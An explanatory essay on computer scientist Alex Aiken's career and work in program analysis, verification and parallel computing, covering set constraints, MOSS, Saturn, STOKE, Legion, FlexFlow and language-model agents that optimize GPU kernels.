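# Alex Aiken: his career in program analysis and verification, and its link to machine-learning safety

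## Who is Alex Aiken, and how did he get from Cornell to Stanford?

Alex Aiken is a computer scientist at Stanford University who works on programming languages. He studies how to find errors in software, how to prove that a program has no errors of a given kind, and how to make programs run fast on machines with many processors. He chaired Stanford's computer science department from 2014 until 2018 or early 2019, and he directs the Computer Science Division at SLAC, a national laboratory that Stanford operates for the US Department of Energy. He also wrote MOSS, a program that universities around the world use to catch copied code in homework. A 2015 grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, funded his project on proving AI software mathematically correct.

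### Errors that testing misses

A small function used in many search routines illustrates what such a proof would involve. It takes two positions in a list, low and high, and returns the position halfway between them by computing (low + high) / 2. A programmer tries it on 0 and 10, gets 5, tries a few more pairs and moves on. But an ordinary 32-bit integer cannot hold a number above 2,147,483,647. If low is 1.2 billion and high is 1.5 billion, both valid positions in a very long list, their sum is too large. On a typical machine it wraps round to −1,594,967,296, and the function returns position −797,483,648, which does not exist. Testing every case is impractical because there are about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pairs in which low is no greater than high, which would take about 73 years at a billion tests a second.

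*Program analysis* means computing facts about a program's behaviour automatically, and *static analysis* does this without running the program. A static analysis for this bug would track the range of values each variable can hold, rather than try out pairs. Both low and high lie between 0 and 2,147,483,647, so their sum lies between 0 and 4,294,967,294, the top of which exceeds the limit. This one calculation covers every pair, and the analysis reports a possible overflow.

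An analysis is *sound* if it never misses an error of the kind it looks for, but sound analyses usually raise false alarms. If the rest of the program never builds a list of more than a thousand entries, for example, the overflow cannot happen, but an analysis that fails to work out that limit will still warn about it. More sophisticated analyses raise fewer false alarms, but none can avoid them on all programs. Rice's theorem, a classical result in computability theory, rules out any automatic method that always finishes and always correctly answers a non-trivial question about what programs compute. Designers therefore have to choose where to be imprecise, and the choice gets harder as programs get longer.

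*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program meets its *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do (here, return the midpoint for every legal pair). This is a stronger requirement than the absence of one kind of error. For the function above, the proof fails at the addition, because machine addition and ordinary addition give different results for large numbers. If the formula is rewritten as low + (high − low) / 2, the proof succeeds, since no intermediate value exceeds high. The proof does not show that the specification is right. If the search routine needed some other position, the function would be provably correct but still wrong for its purpose.

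### Cornell and IBM

Aiken took a bachelor's degree in computer science and music at Bowling Green State University in 1983 (he played the trombone) and a doctorate at Cornell in 1988. Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Alexander Scott Aiken* and Academic Tree's *Alex Aiken* both list Alexandru Nicolau as his adviser. His doctoral research was about making programs run faster rather than finding errors in them. The journal article *A theory of compaction-based parallelization* (1990) has nearly the same title as his thesis and deals with "fine-grain" parallelism, meaning the parallelism available among individual machine instructions.

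For example, a loop might repeatedly load a number, multiply it and store the result. The three steps must happen in order for each number, but a processor that can do several things at once may store the first result while it multiplies the second number and loads the third. Once this overlap is under way, the loop produces a result at every step instead of every third step. Compiler writers call this technique software pipelining. Percolation scheduling, another of the article's topics, creates such overlaps through many small rewrites. Each rewrite moves an instruction earlier in the program, past others that it does not depend on, and the process continues until instructions that can run together are grouped.

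Each of those rewrites has to leave the program's answer unchanged, so making a program faster also raises the problem of keeping it correct. Aiken returned to both problems many years later with STOKE, which searches for faster machine code, and Legion, a system for programming parallel computers.

Aiken was a research staff member at IBM's Almaden Research Center in California from 1988 to 1993. John Backus, who had led the team that created FORTRAN in the 1950s, was then at IBM working on functional programming, a style in which the programmer describes the desired result and leaves out most of the step-by-step instructions. Riseupp's *A Distinguished Pioneer in Programming Languages and Computer Science* places Aiken in Backus's group. Riseupp sells courses, and its biography is weak evidence on its own, but other evidence is consistent with it. The New York Times obituary of Backus,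 reproduced in MacTutor's *John W. Backus, 82, Fortran Developer, Dies*, identifies Aiken as a former IBM researcher and quotes him on how much functional programming owed to Backus. Aiken also delivered the memorial for Backus at a leading programming-languages conference in 2007.

Aiken comes closest to stating how he thinks research should be run in a tribute to Backus printed that year in *USENIX notes*. Aiken (2007) wrote that Backus practised "almost no management at all". Backus set the project's direction, kept it funded, and said that his only real contribution to FORTRAN had been breaking up the chess games after lunch. Aiken admired him for letting the technical constraints of a poorly understood problem guide the work, rather than a manager's early guess at the solution. He called this a great trick that is hard to pull off, because projects that ambitious succeed only after many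 failures.

### Berkeley

In 1993 Aiken moved to the University of California, Berkeley, as a professor of electrical engineering and computer sciences. He stayed for ten years, during which program analysis became his main subject. ACM SIGPLAN, the programming-languages group of the Association for Computing Machinery, traces the work recognized by its *Programming Languages Achievement Award* back to "soft typing" for functional programs. A soft typing system works out which kinds of value each expression can produce, and leaves a run-time check only where it cannot show that an operation is safe. Aiken then used set constraints, which are inclusions between sets of values, to build analyses for other languages.

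In 2000, according to Academic Tree's list, Aiken and two of his students, Manuel Fähndrich and Zhendong Su, published a method for detecting races in Relay Ladder Logic, a language for programming industrial controllers. A race is an error in which the outcome depends on the order in which events happen to occur. Aiken also worked on high-performance computing, as one of the designers of Titanium, a dialect of Java for parallel scientific programs.

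BibSLEIGH's *Alex Aiken* lists him as editor of the 1999 and 2003 proceedings of POPL, one of the two flagship conferences on programming languages. He has since run the selection of papers for the other, PLDI, as its program chair.

### Stanford and SLAC

Aiken joined the Stanford faculty in 2003 and now holds the Alcatel-Lucent chair. He influenced teaching there before he ran the department. In 2010, he, Mehran Sahami and Julie Zelenski published a paper on redesigning the computer science curriculum "to reflect a diverse field" (dblp, *Alex Aiken*). The redesign, which began in 2008, replaced one rigid set of courses with tracks in areas such as artificial intelligence and graphics.

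Aiken succeeded Jennifer Widom as chair of Computer Science in 2014 (Stanford News, 2017). According to Stanford Engineering's *Alex Aiken named chair of Computer Science*, the incoming and outgoing deans of engineering, Persis Drell and Jim Plummer, chose him jointly. The end of his term is harder to date. On his home page, *Alex Aiken*, he lists the 2018 commencement speech among those he gave as chair and puts the "(almost) end" of his term in that year. SC17's *Alex Aiken* and the corresponding biography from SC18, the supercomputing conferences of 2017 and 2018, both call him the current chair. By February 19, 2019, The Stanford Daily's *CS in Crisis* (2019) was calling him the former chair and John Mitchell the newly appointed one. The handover therefore took place between mid-2018 and that February. The SC18 biography does little to narrow the range, since conference biographies can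 easily be out of date.

Most of what is on record about the job concerns student numbers. The Stanford Daily reported that undergraduate enrolment in computer science had grown fivefold in ten years, and that the department had a fifth of the university's majors but four percent of its faculty and staff. Other universities were capping their programmes. When a campus newsletter claimed in 2016 that Stanford would do the same, Aiken and Sahami replied that there was "zero chance" of it. The policy kept the subject open to anyone who wanted it, but in 2017 a visiting committee of outside academics and industry professionals described the growth as unsustainable. The committee found that twice as many of the department's faculty had left in the past decade as in the forty years before. High house prices and industry salaries may explain part of that. Eric Roberts, who built the introductory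 courses, said he had left because there were too many students for too few teachers.

While still chair, Aiken became director of SLAC's new Computer Science Division on April 1, 2016, and his home page still listed the position in 2026. The division grew out of conversations he began in the fall of 2014 with Pat Hanrahan, a computer graphics researcher at Stanford, and Tom Abel, an astrophysicist who specialises in simulation. It was meant to help scientists handle the growing volume of data from their instruments. SLAC (2016) expected the Large Synoptic Survey Telescope in Chile to produce 6 million gigabytes a year, and an upgraded X-ray laser at the laboratory to produce a thousand times more data than its predecessor. Scientists with a few days of experimental time needed to know during the experiment which measurements were worth keeping.

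Aiken's task was to build a group that could work on this for longer than a university normally can. Stanford professors do most of their research through doctoral students and postdocs, so projects tend to last three to five years. He was hiring four permanent staff scientists, planned to expand to 10 to 15 researchers, and had to find outside grants to make the division pay for itself. He also spent his own research time there, working on programming for exascale computers, which perform a billion billion calculations a second. His full title now includes professorships of particle physics and astrophysics and of photon science, according to Stanford Engineering's *Alex Aiken*.

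*ACM Fellows Honored*, in Communications of the ACM, lists Aiken among 44 new ACM Fellows to be inducted in June 2009. *Kathryn McKinley Named ACM Fellow* (Norman, 2009) shows that they were the 2008 class. Aiken also won a National Young Investigator award, which the National Science Foundation gave to academics early in their careers, and Phi Beta Kappa's teaching award. His biographies don't date either award, but he had both by the time he became chair.

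Aiken received SIGPLAN's Programming Languages Achievement Award in 2019. The citation credits him with "fundamental, pioneering or breakthrough contributions" in areas that include program analysis, statistical bug-finding and parallel programming, and ranks his work on constraint-based analysis as perhaps the most significant. According to the citation, he was probably the most prolific author at POPL and PLDI up to then. The bibliographic profile *Alex Aiken* lists at least 225 papers between 1986 and 2025.

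### Students and collaborators

He wrote few of those papers alone. According to SIGPLAN, 24 doctoral students had graduated under him by 2019. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists only 11 of them, including several who went on to lead their own research groups.

Jeffrey Foster, who finished at Berkeley in 2002, worked with Aiken on type qualifiers, which are labels that a programmer attaches to data, such as "untrusted", so that a tool can check where the data flows. Foster later became a professor at the University of Maryland and then at Tufts. Zhendong Su, who took part in the Relay Ladder Logic work, also graduated in 2002 and went on to the University of California, Davis, and ETH Zurich. Ben Liblit, who finished in 2004, developed cooperative bug isolation with Aiken. The method gathers small samples of data from users' copies of a program, then looks for conditions that statistically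 predict a crash. Liblit joined the faculty of the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

Of the Stanford students, Isil Dillig has stayed closest to the central problem of precision. Her 2008 paper with Aiken and Thomas Dillig presented an analysis that tracks which branches a program has taken, and so avoids false alarms that come from combining branches no single run could follow. In 2012 the three addressed the remaining alarms. When their analysis could not determine whether a warning was real, it generated a small question for the programmer whose answer would help settle the matter. Dillig became a professor at the University of Texas at Austin and won ACM SIGPLAN's *Robin Milner Young Researcher Award* in 2025. The citation particularly credits her for combining formal methods with machine learning, including the use of language models to generate code from specifications.

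Others came to machine learning through work on making programs run faster. Michael Bauer was the first author of the 2012 paper that introduced Legion, and has continued to develop it with Aiken while working at the chip maker Nvidia. Zhihao Jia, a doctoral student until 2020, worked with Aiken on FlexFlow, which uses Legion to spread the training of neural networks across many processors, and then joined the faculty of Carnegie Mellon. Osbert Bastani, who graduated in 2017 and went to the University of Pennsylvania, wrote several papers with Aiken and Percy Liang, a machine-learning researcher at Stanford, including one on learning specifications for library code that an analysis cannot inspect. In 2023 Wonyeol Lee, then finishing a doctorate, published a study with Aiken and Sejun Park of automatic differentiation, which computes the derivatives used to train a neural network. They asked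 whether its results are still correct when the network's parameters are limited to the numbers a machine can represent.

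## How do his program analyses find errors and copied code?

### Set constraints

Soft typing requires knowing which values a program's expressions can produce on any input, but running the program shows them for only one input at a time. Aiken instead treated the possible values as sets, wrote down how the sets must relate to one another, and solved for them.

Take a program that starts with an empty list and puts the item a on the front of it some unknown number of times:

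```
x := nil
while there is more input:
    x := cons(a, x)
```

Here nil is the empty list, and cons(a, x) is the list x with a added at the front. Let X be the set of all values that x holds at any point in any run. The first line stores the empty list in x, which gives the constraint nil ⊆ X, where ⊆ means "is a subset of". The last line adds an a to the front of x and stores the result back in x, which gives cons(a, X) ⊆ X. Neither constraint depends on the other lines of the program, so a tool can generate them one line at a time.

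A *solution* assigns a set to every variable so that all the inclusions are true. The useful solution is the smallest. Letting X contain every possible value is also a solution, but it gives the programmer no information. The first constraint requires X to contain nil. The second then requires it to contain the list [a], then [a, a], and so on without end. The set of all finite lists of a's, including the empty one, satisfies both constraints, and every other solution contains it, so it is the *least solution*.

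Suppose a later line takes the first element of x, which fails on an empty list. That line adds the constraint X ⊆ N, where N is the set of non-empty lists. The solver combines nil ⊆ X and X ⊆ N to derive nil ⊆ N, which is false, so the tool reports a possible error. The report may be a false alarm. If the input always has at least one item, x is never empty when the program reaches that line, but X still includes nil because it combines x's values from the whole run.

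Aiken and Wimmers (1992), in *Solving systems of set constraints*, proved that this kind of rewriting works even when the constraints use unrestricted unions and complements (the complement of a set is everything outside it). Their algorithm transforms the constraints without changing the solutions, until it either finds a contradiction or can write out all the solutions. It has to produce all of them because, once complements are allowed, there may be no least solution, meaning one contained in every other. Aiken's *Introduction to Set Constraint-Based Program Analysis* gives the example of a set X that contains a number exactly when it does not contain the next one. The even numbers and the odd numbers both satisfy this, and neither set contains the other.

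The idea of analysing programs with inclusions predates Aiken's work. John Reynolds proposed it for Lisp in 1969, and Nevin Heintze and Joxan Jaffar coined the term "set constraints" in 1990. Aiken argued that the approach was general. He showed that three standard analyses, which separate groups of researchers had developed over many years, were all set-constraint problems. One works out which variables a program will still need at a given point, another infers types, and the third works out which functions a call might reach. The designer of a new analysis could therefore write only the rules that generate constraints and use an existing solver. A proof that the analysis is sound would also concern only the constraints, whatever algorithm solved them.

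Solving set constraints in full generality is NEXPTIME-complete, so on the hardest cases any algorithm's running time grows at least exponentially. Many useful analyses need only a restricted form, which a solver can handle in time proportional to n³, where n is the size of the constraints. The chaining step takes cubic time because each of up to n variables can have up to n sets below it and n sets above it, and the solver may have to combine every pair. A program a hundred times longer could therefore take a million times as long to analyze. Replacing inclusions with equations brings the time down to nearly linear but loses precision. If the program copies y into x, an equation forces the two variables to have the same set, so anything that x receives later also appears to be a possible value of y.

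In *Making Set-Constraint Program Analyses Scale*, Fähndrich and Aiken (1996) reported that the largest program they had analysed was a parser generator of 6,017 lines, which they believed was the largest any set-constraint system had handled. The analysis took 552 seconds on a 64 MHz workstation, and their goal was to analyse programs of 100,000 lines. Memory worried them more than speed, because they had seen the solved constraints take up space proportional to the square of the program's size. Their remedy was to analyse parts of a program separately and simplify the constraints for each part before merging them.

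One of those simplifications applies when X ⊆ Y and Y ⊆ X. The two sets are then equal, so the solver can treat them as one variable instead of passing every value round the cycle. Such cycles often appear only as the solver adds new inclusions. Fahndrich, Foster and colleagues (1998), in *Partial Online Cycle Elimination in Inclusion Constraint Graphs*, looked for them during solving and cut the analysis time on large problems by orders of magnitude. This made it feasible to analyze much larger programs. Points-to analysis, which works out what each pointer in a program may refer to, is a common use of inclusion constraints, but Wimmer, Stancu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Type-Based Points-to Analysis with Saturation*, found that it still often scales poorly when applied to a large application as a whole.

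### MOSS and winnowing

Catching copied homework is also a problem of scale. A class of 300 students produces 44,850 pairs of submissions, and the copied part may be a small piece of each file. To help detect copying, Aiken has offered MOSS (Measure of Software Similarity) as an internet service since 1997. *Winnowing*, a 2003 paper by Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, describes its method, which avoids comparing the files pair by pair.

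MOSS first removes differences that a student could easily introduce. For example, it can strip out spaces and replace every variable name with the same letter. It then *hashes* every substring of k characters, which means it computes a number from the characters so that equal substrings always get the same number and different ones almost never do. There are nearly as many substrings as characters, so storing all the hashes would take more room than the files themselves. MOSS therefore has to keep a small selection of hashes, called *fingerprints*, and make the same selection wherever the same text appears.

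Keeping every fiftieth hash doesn't work, because adding one character at the top of a file shifts all the positions. Keeping only the hashes divisible by 50 avoids that problem but can still miss a copied passage that contains none. When Schleimer and colleagues tried this second method on web pages, they found a stretch of nearly 30,000 characters from which it kept no hashes.

Winnowing slides a window of w hashes along the sequence and keeps the smallest hash in each window (the rightmost, if there is a tie). The paper's example is a line from a pop song which, without spaces and punctuation, reads "adorunrunrunadorunrun". It has 17 substrings of length k = 5, starting with "adoru", "dorun" and "orunr". Suppose the first twelve have the hashes 77, 74, 42, 17, 98, 50, 17, 98, 8, 88, 67 and 39. The last five substrings are the same as the first five, so they have the same hashes.

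With w = 4, the first window is (77, 74, 42, 17) and its minimum is 17. The second is (74, 42, 17, 98), whose minimum is the same 17, so the method stores nothing new. Across all 14 windows, it keeps only five fingerprints: 17, 17, 8, 39 and 17, each with its position.

If another document contains the eight characters "dorunrun" in the middle, they produce the hashes 74, 42, 17 and 98, which fill one window. The choice within a window depends only on its contents, so the second document also stores 17 for that passage, and the two files share a fingerprint. In general, any shared passage of at least w + k − 1 characters contains a full window, so winnowing always detects it. It never reports a match shorter than k characters. Between those two lengths, detection depends on which hashes are smallest.

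The expected share of hashes that winnowing keeps, its *density*, is 2/(w + 1) if the hashes behave like random numbers. When the window moves one place to the right, the old and new windows together cover w + 1 hashes, and the smallest of these is equally likely to be in any position. If it lies in the overlap, both windows select it and the new window adds nothing. The new window adds a fingerprint only if the smallest hash has just dropped out or just come in, which has a probability of 2/(w + 1). Schleimer and colleagues also proved that any method that chooses hashes only by a window's contents must have a density of at least 1.5/(w + 1), so there was limited room for improvement.

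They checked the formula on 500,000 web pages with k = 50 and w = 100, which guarantees detection of any shared passage of at least 149 characters. Winnowing kept 1.986 percent of nearly two billion hashes, close to the predicted 1.980 percent. The prediction did not hold for highly repetitive text. In a long row of zeros, all the hashes are equal, so the rule of choosing the rightmost one selects a new copy in every window. MOSS therefore uses a variant that breaks ties by keeping the previous window's choice.

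To compare a whole class's submissions, MOSS builds an index from each fingerprint to the places where it occurs, like a search engine's index, and looks up every file's fingerprints in it. It then ranks pairs of files by how many fingerprints they share and marks the matching passages in the original files for the instructor to read.

The instructor still has to judge what a match means. Two students may have worked together with permission, or both may have adapted the same textbook example, and a match does not show who copied from whom. MOSS can ignore code that the instructor handed out, but only if the instructor supplies it. Schleimer and colleagues found that for each type of document, there was a value of k that gave mostly real copying, while a slightly smaller value brought in many coincidental matches. They also wrote that no one had ever reported a false positive, but they were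 referring to hash collisions, in which two different substrings get the same number, and not to students wrongly suspected of cheating.

### Saturn

The set X in the list example held every value of x from the whole run, with no record of which path the program had taken to produce it. In operating-system code this causes a great many false alarms. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, uses *locks* to stop two processors from changing the same data at once. A piece of code takes the lock, makes its change and releases the lock. Taking a lock twice in a row can hang the machine. Kernel programmers often write code of this form:

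```
if (flag) lock(l);
...
if (flag) unlock(l);
```

This is correct as long as nothing in between changes the flag. But an analysis that merges the two branches after the first line records only that the lock may be held or free. It then warns that the last line might release a lock that isn't held.

Yichen Xie and Aiken built Saturn to keep the paths apart. They introduced it in *Scalable error detection using boolean satisfiability* (2005) and described it at greater length in *SATURN* (2007). Saturn attaches a *guard* to each statement, a Boolean formula that is true exactly when the statement runs. Suppose the lock starts out free. After the first line, it is held if flag is true and free if flag is false. The guard on the unlock is flag, so the unlock runs only if flag is true. The supposed error also requires the lock to be free, which happens only if flag is false. Saturn passes the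 formula "flag and not flag" to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a Boolean formula true. No such values exist, so Saturn rules out the error.

If the code in between might change the flag, Saturn gives the second test its own variable, flag2. The formula becomes "flag2 and not flag", which is true when flag is false and flag2 is true. Saturn then reports an error, and those two values describe a run that would cause it.

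Saturn treats numbers in the same way, with a separate formula for each bit of an integer. It would therefore compute the overflowing sum in the search routine as the same wrong negative number that a real machine produces. Such precision takes a lot of computation, because the time to solve a SAT problem can grow exponentially with its size, and a single formula for the whole kernel would take far too long to solve.

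Instead Saturn analyses one function at a time, starting with those that call no others, and stores a short *summary* of each. For locks, the summary lists which starting states (held or free) can lead to which final states (held, free or error). When one function calls another, Saturn uses the called function's summary in place of its code. Xie and Aiken at first recorded only the changes of state. They had to add the return value because Linux has "trylock" functions, which try to take a lock and return a value indicating whether they succeeded. The researchers described about 40 basic locking functions by hand, and Saturn worked out the rest.

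They ran it on version 2.6.5 of the kernel, which had 4.8 million lines of code and 63,850 functions. The run took just under 20 hours on one desktop computer and produced 300 warnings. Xie and Aiken judged 179 of these to be real, previously unreported errors and 121, or 40 percent, to be false alarms. Kernel developers confirmed and fixed a number of the errors. About three quarters of the errors involved more than one function. In one sound driver, for example, a function took a lock and then called another function that began by taking the same lock.

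Many of the false alarms occurred because the summaries left out information, such as the state of a lock when a function signalled it through one of its parameters. Others occurred because programmers used trylock only to check whether a lock was held, or used semaphores, which Saturn treated as locks, to count resources.

A second checker looked for memory leaks, in which a program loses track of memory without releasing it. In 6.8 million lines of code, from five applications and a later version of the kernel, it found 455 leaks and raised 55 false alarms, which were 11 percent of its reports. Since Saturn analyzes functions separately, it could also divide the work among about 80 computers, which cut the time for the kernel from 23 hours to 50 minutes.

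Saturn's two checkers give up soundness to produce more useful warnings on very large programs. The lock checker follows each loop for at most two rounds, so it misses an error that first appears in the third. It analyses recursive functions only once. It also assumes that two pointers passed into a function refer to different objects. If a function takes lock p and then lock q, and some caller passes the same lock for both, the program can hang and Saturn will give no warning. It also skipped fewer than 2 percent of lock-related functions, which exceeded its time or memory limits or which it could not process. A lack of warnings therefore doesn't prove that the locking is correct, and Xie and Aiken said that Saturn was a tool for finding bugs and did not verify programs. The framework does allow sound analyses, and Brian Hackett and Aiken built one for pointers in 2005.

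Cooperative bug isolation, Aiken's work with Ben Liblit, looked for bugs using data from users' actual runs of a program instead of trying to cover every possible run. *Scalable Statistical Bug Isolation* (2005), by Liblit, Naik and colleagues including Aiken and the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan, dealt with programs that have several bugs at once, which earlier statistical methods handled poorly. Their algorithm separated the effects of the different bugs and found serious, previously unknown crashing bugs in widely used software.

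## How did his work on faster programs lead to machine learning?

### STOKE

Solvers like the one in Saturn can also prove that two pieces of code always give the same result. Aiken used one for this when he returned to the subject of his doctorate, making programs faster. A compiler speeds up code through many small rewrites, whereas *superoptimization* searches for the fastest instruction sequence that computes the same result as a given one. A superoptimizer that Aiken built with Sorav Bansal in 2006 tried every short sequence. Because the number of sequences grows exponentially with length, it could replace at most six instructions with at most three.

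Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, gave up on trying everything. Their system, STOKE, makes random edits to machine code. An edit may change an instruction's operation (from add to subtract, say), change one of the registers or constants it uses, swap two instructions, or replace a whole instruction with a random one or a blank. STOKE then computes a cost for the edited code:

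cost = incorrectness + running time

Incorrectness is mainly the number of output bits that differ from the original program's on a set of test inputs. If the original returns 12 (1100 in binary) and the new code returns 14 (1110), one bit is wrong. Crashes add a penalty. Running time is estimated by adding up the instructions' usual delays.

STOKE always accepts an edit that lowers the cost. If an edit changes the cost by Δcost, the probability of accepting it is

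min(1, exp(−β·Δcost))

where β is a constant that sets how strict the search is. (One formula in the paper has the ratio of the two costs where the difference should be, but the next step of the derivation uses the difference.) Suppose an edit deletes an instruction that takes three cycles, and five output bits become wrong. The cost rises by 2. At β = 1, STOKE accepts the edit with probability exp(−2), or about 13.5 percent. The experiments used β = 0.1, which raises the probability to about 82 percent.

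Accepting worse code helps because it is often a step toward better code. The next edit might insert a one-cycle instruction that corrects all five bits. The cost would then fall by 4, to 2 below where it started, but a search that accepted only improvements would never have made the first edit.

The search is still very unlikely to get through a long series of changes that worsen the program's score. It would have to do this to replace a whole method of calculation, because it would need to build the new method beside the old one before deleting anything. STOKE therefore also runs a search that starts from random instructions and at first looks only for correct code, ignoring speed. It gives partial credit for a correct value in the wrong register. Without that credit, the search in one experiment did only slightly better than random editing.

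Passing the tests doesn't prove that the new code is correct. STOKE uses 32 tests by default, and code that is wrong on one input in a million has a better than 99.99 percent chance of passing 32 random ones. Once a candidate passes them all, STOKE translates it and the original program into logical formulas and uses a theorem prover to look for a starting state from which their outputs differ. If the prover finds one, STOKE adds it to the tests. If none exists, the two programs are equivalent on every input. STOKE still needs the tests because it could run almost 500,000 of them a second, but fewer than 100 proofs.

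STOKE's main speed result was for Montgomery multiplication, a routine from the OpenSSL encryption library. Starting from 116 lines of unoptimized code, STOKE found an 11-instruction version that ran 1.6 times as fast as the output of the gcc compiler at its highest standard setting. It was also slightly faster than OpenSSL's assembly code, which experts had written by hand. The compiler's version did four multiplications and combined the results, while STOKE's used a single instruction that multiplies two 64-bit numbers and keeps all 128 bits of the answer.

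This version of STOKE could not handle loops, so it produced slower code than gcc for a routine that walks through a linked list. Aiken and his students later extended the equivalence proofs to loops. STOKE also had trouble when finding almost-correct code didn't help it find the right answer. For example, a function that rounds a number up to the next power of two returns a single 1 bit among zeros, so code that always returns zero is wrong by only one bit per test. From a random start, the search settled on code like that and never found a correct version.

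Machine learning soon entered this line of work from outside, when *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) applied it to STOKE's search.

### Legion

STOKE improves a few dozen instructions on one processor. On a supercomputer, much of the time goes into moving data among many processors, and the programmer usually has to work out which calculations can safely run at the same time. *Legion* (Bauer, Treichler and colleagues, 2012) presented a system that works this out while the program runs.

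A Legion program keeps its shared data in *logical regions*, which are tables with a row for each item and a column for each field. The program can divide a region into smaller ones. It does its work in *tasks*, which are functions that declare which regions they use and what *privileges* they have on them, such as permission to read or write.

Take a region that holds the temperatures at 1,000 points along a metal rod, divided into a left half L and a right half R. The program calls three tasks in this order:

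```
average(L)    reads L
maximum(L)    reads L
heat(R)       reads and writes R
```

Two tasks can run at once if their regions share no data or if both tasks only read. The first two tasks only read L, and the third changes R, which shares no points with L, so Legion can run all three at once. If the third call were heat(L), it would have to wait for the first two to finish, or the average might mix old temperatures with new ones. The third task would also have to wait if the two halves overlapped by even one point. Legion makes these comparisons for every task and builds a graph of which tasks must wait for which others.

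Legion computes how to divide a program's data while the program runs, and the pieces may overlap. Treichler, Bauer and Aiken argued in *Language Support for Dynamic, Hierarchical Data Partitioning* that in many important programs the right division depends on the data itself, whereas other proposals at the time fixed the division before the program ran. Computing the division during the run means that some safety checks must happen then too, but the three found that checking for overlaps added negligible overhead.

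If the graph leaves out a necessary wait, the result is a race, the kind of error Aiken had looked for in industrial controllers. In 2018 he, Wonchan Lee and two colleagues proved that a model of the algorithm includes every wait the program needs. The proof does not extend to Legion's own code.

The abstracts in Legion's *Publications* report a speedup of up to 62.5 times on 96 graphics processors (GPUs), in tests of three real applications in 2013. The Legion version of S3D, a combustion simulator in practical use, ran up to 3.68 times as fast as a Fortran version that used only ordinary processors. It ran up to 1.88 times as fast as code that other programmers had tuned by hand for GPUs, which is the fairer comparison. Legion also became part of the US programme for exascale machines, the kind Aiken was working on at SLAC. The Exascale Computing Project (2019) lists Pat McCormick of Los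 Alamos National Laboratory as Legion's leader there. Legion was not easy to learn. Aiken and Bauer (2023) wrote in *Programming with Legion* that newcomers had relied on examples, lore from the team, research papers and the source code.

### FlexFlow

Training a neural network repeats one very large calculation many times, so dividing it among processors more efficiently saves time at every step. The usual method is *data parallelism*, in which each GPU holds a copy of the whole network and processes different examples. The GPUs then combine their updates to the network's parameters, which is slow for layers with many parameters. In *model parallelism*, each GPU holds a different part of the network. This avoids exchanging updates, but a GPU often has to wait for another's results.

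In *Beyond Data and Model Parallelism for Deep Neural Networks*, Jia, Zaharia and Aiken (2018) presented FlexFlow, a system that can divide each operation in a neural network differently. It can split an operation by examples, by parameters, by position within an example (such as the top and bottom of an image), or by a combination of these. It can also run different operations on different GPUs. For example, two GPUs might share a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. If FlexFlow splits the examples, both GPUs need the whole matrix and must exchange updates for all of it. If it splits the matrix, each GPU keeps and updates only half of the weights, but both need every example. The better choice depends on the layer and on the speed of the connections between the GPUs.

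The number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of operations, so FlexFlow searches them the way STOKE searches programs. It picks an operation at random, randomly chooses a new way to divide it, and uses STOKE's rule to decide whether to accept the change. It scores each plan only by the predicted time for one training step. Unlike STOKE, it needs no term for incorrectness, because every plan performs the same calculation.

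Running each plan to time it would take too long, so FlexFlow measures each type of operation once for each size and simulates the rest, including the data transfers. The predictions were within 30 percent of the real times and, more importantly for the search, ranked the plans for a given network and machine correctly. The method assumes that an operation takes the same time regardless of its input values, which was true of the networks tested but not of all programs. FlexFlow runs the chosen plan on Legion because the main deep-learning systems of the time could split a single operation only by dividing up the examples.

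On five of six networks, FlexFlow's plans were 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast as data parallelism and plans designed by experts. On the sixth, an image classifier called ResNet-101, it improved little on data parallelism. The largest gain was over an earlier system that used reinforcement learning to place operations on four GPUs. FlexFlow's plans were 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast, and it found them in 14 to 40 seconds, while the earlier system took 12 to 27 hours. When Jia and his colleagues trained an image classifier to a fixed accuracy on 16 GPUs, FlexFlow took 38 percent less time than Google's TensorFlow framework.

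This is capability work because faster training makes a given model cheaper, or a larger one affordable, whether or not the model is safe. FlexFlow carries out the same training as before, so it doesn't correct faults in the data or the objective.

### Random search and equality saturation

Aiken recently re-examined how well this kind of search works. By then many researchers preferred *equality saturation*, which applies rewrite rules such as x + y = y + x, stores all the resulting versions of an expression in a compact structure called an e-graph, and then extracts the most efficient one. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rewrite System Showdown* that nobody had rigorously compared the two approaches.

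Hong and colleagues' random search also uses rewrite rules, so unlike STOKE it changes only the form of an expression and is meant to keep its meaning. It holds one version of the expression at a time and starts again when it gets stuck. On most tests, random search and equality saturation had ten seconds each, but random search ran on 128 threads and equality saturation on one. Hong and colleagues considered this fair because random search is so easy to run in parallel, though it gave their method far more computing time.

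One test was to find the order for multiplying a chain of matrices that takes the fewest multiplications of numbers. For matrices of sizes 2 × 3, 3 × 4 and 4 × 5, starting with the first two takes 64 multiplications, and starting with the last two takes 90. Random search stayed within 0.3 percent of the minimum for chains of up to 1,000 matrices. Equality saturation was nearly as good up to about 300 matrices and then fell behind. Each method solved 26 of 35 trigonometry exercises, though not the same 26. Of 5,786 inequalities from a compiler, equality saturation solved 2,659 and random search solved 2,482.

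Random search did worst when many parts of an expression had to change before the cost fell at all. If N parts each have two possible forms and all must be in the right form at the same time, the expected search time grows like 2^N, while an e-graph can hold both forms of every part at once. STOKE had similarly failed on the power-of-two function because the cost gave the search no guidance.

### GPU kernels

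Language models now write and optimize *kernels*, the programs that run on a GPU. Aiken has worked both on producing faster kernels this way and on checking the results.

*Astra* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) divided the work among four agents, all running OpenAI's o4-mini model. One wrote tests, one measured speed, one planned changes and one wrote the code. They worked for five rounds on each of three kernels from SGLang, a system that companies use to run language models. The new kernels were 1.32 times as fast on average. A single agent doing all four jobs produced kernels that were 1.08 times as fast, and it made the most complicated kernel slower because it had measured speed on unrepresentative inputs. Wei and colleagues judged correctness by comparing outputs on tests they wrote themselves. All three kernels passed, but three is a small sample, and passing the tests does not prove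 the kernels correct.

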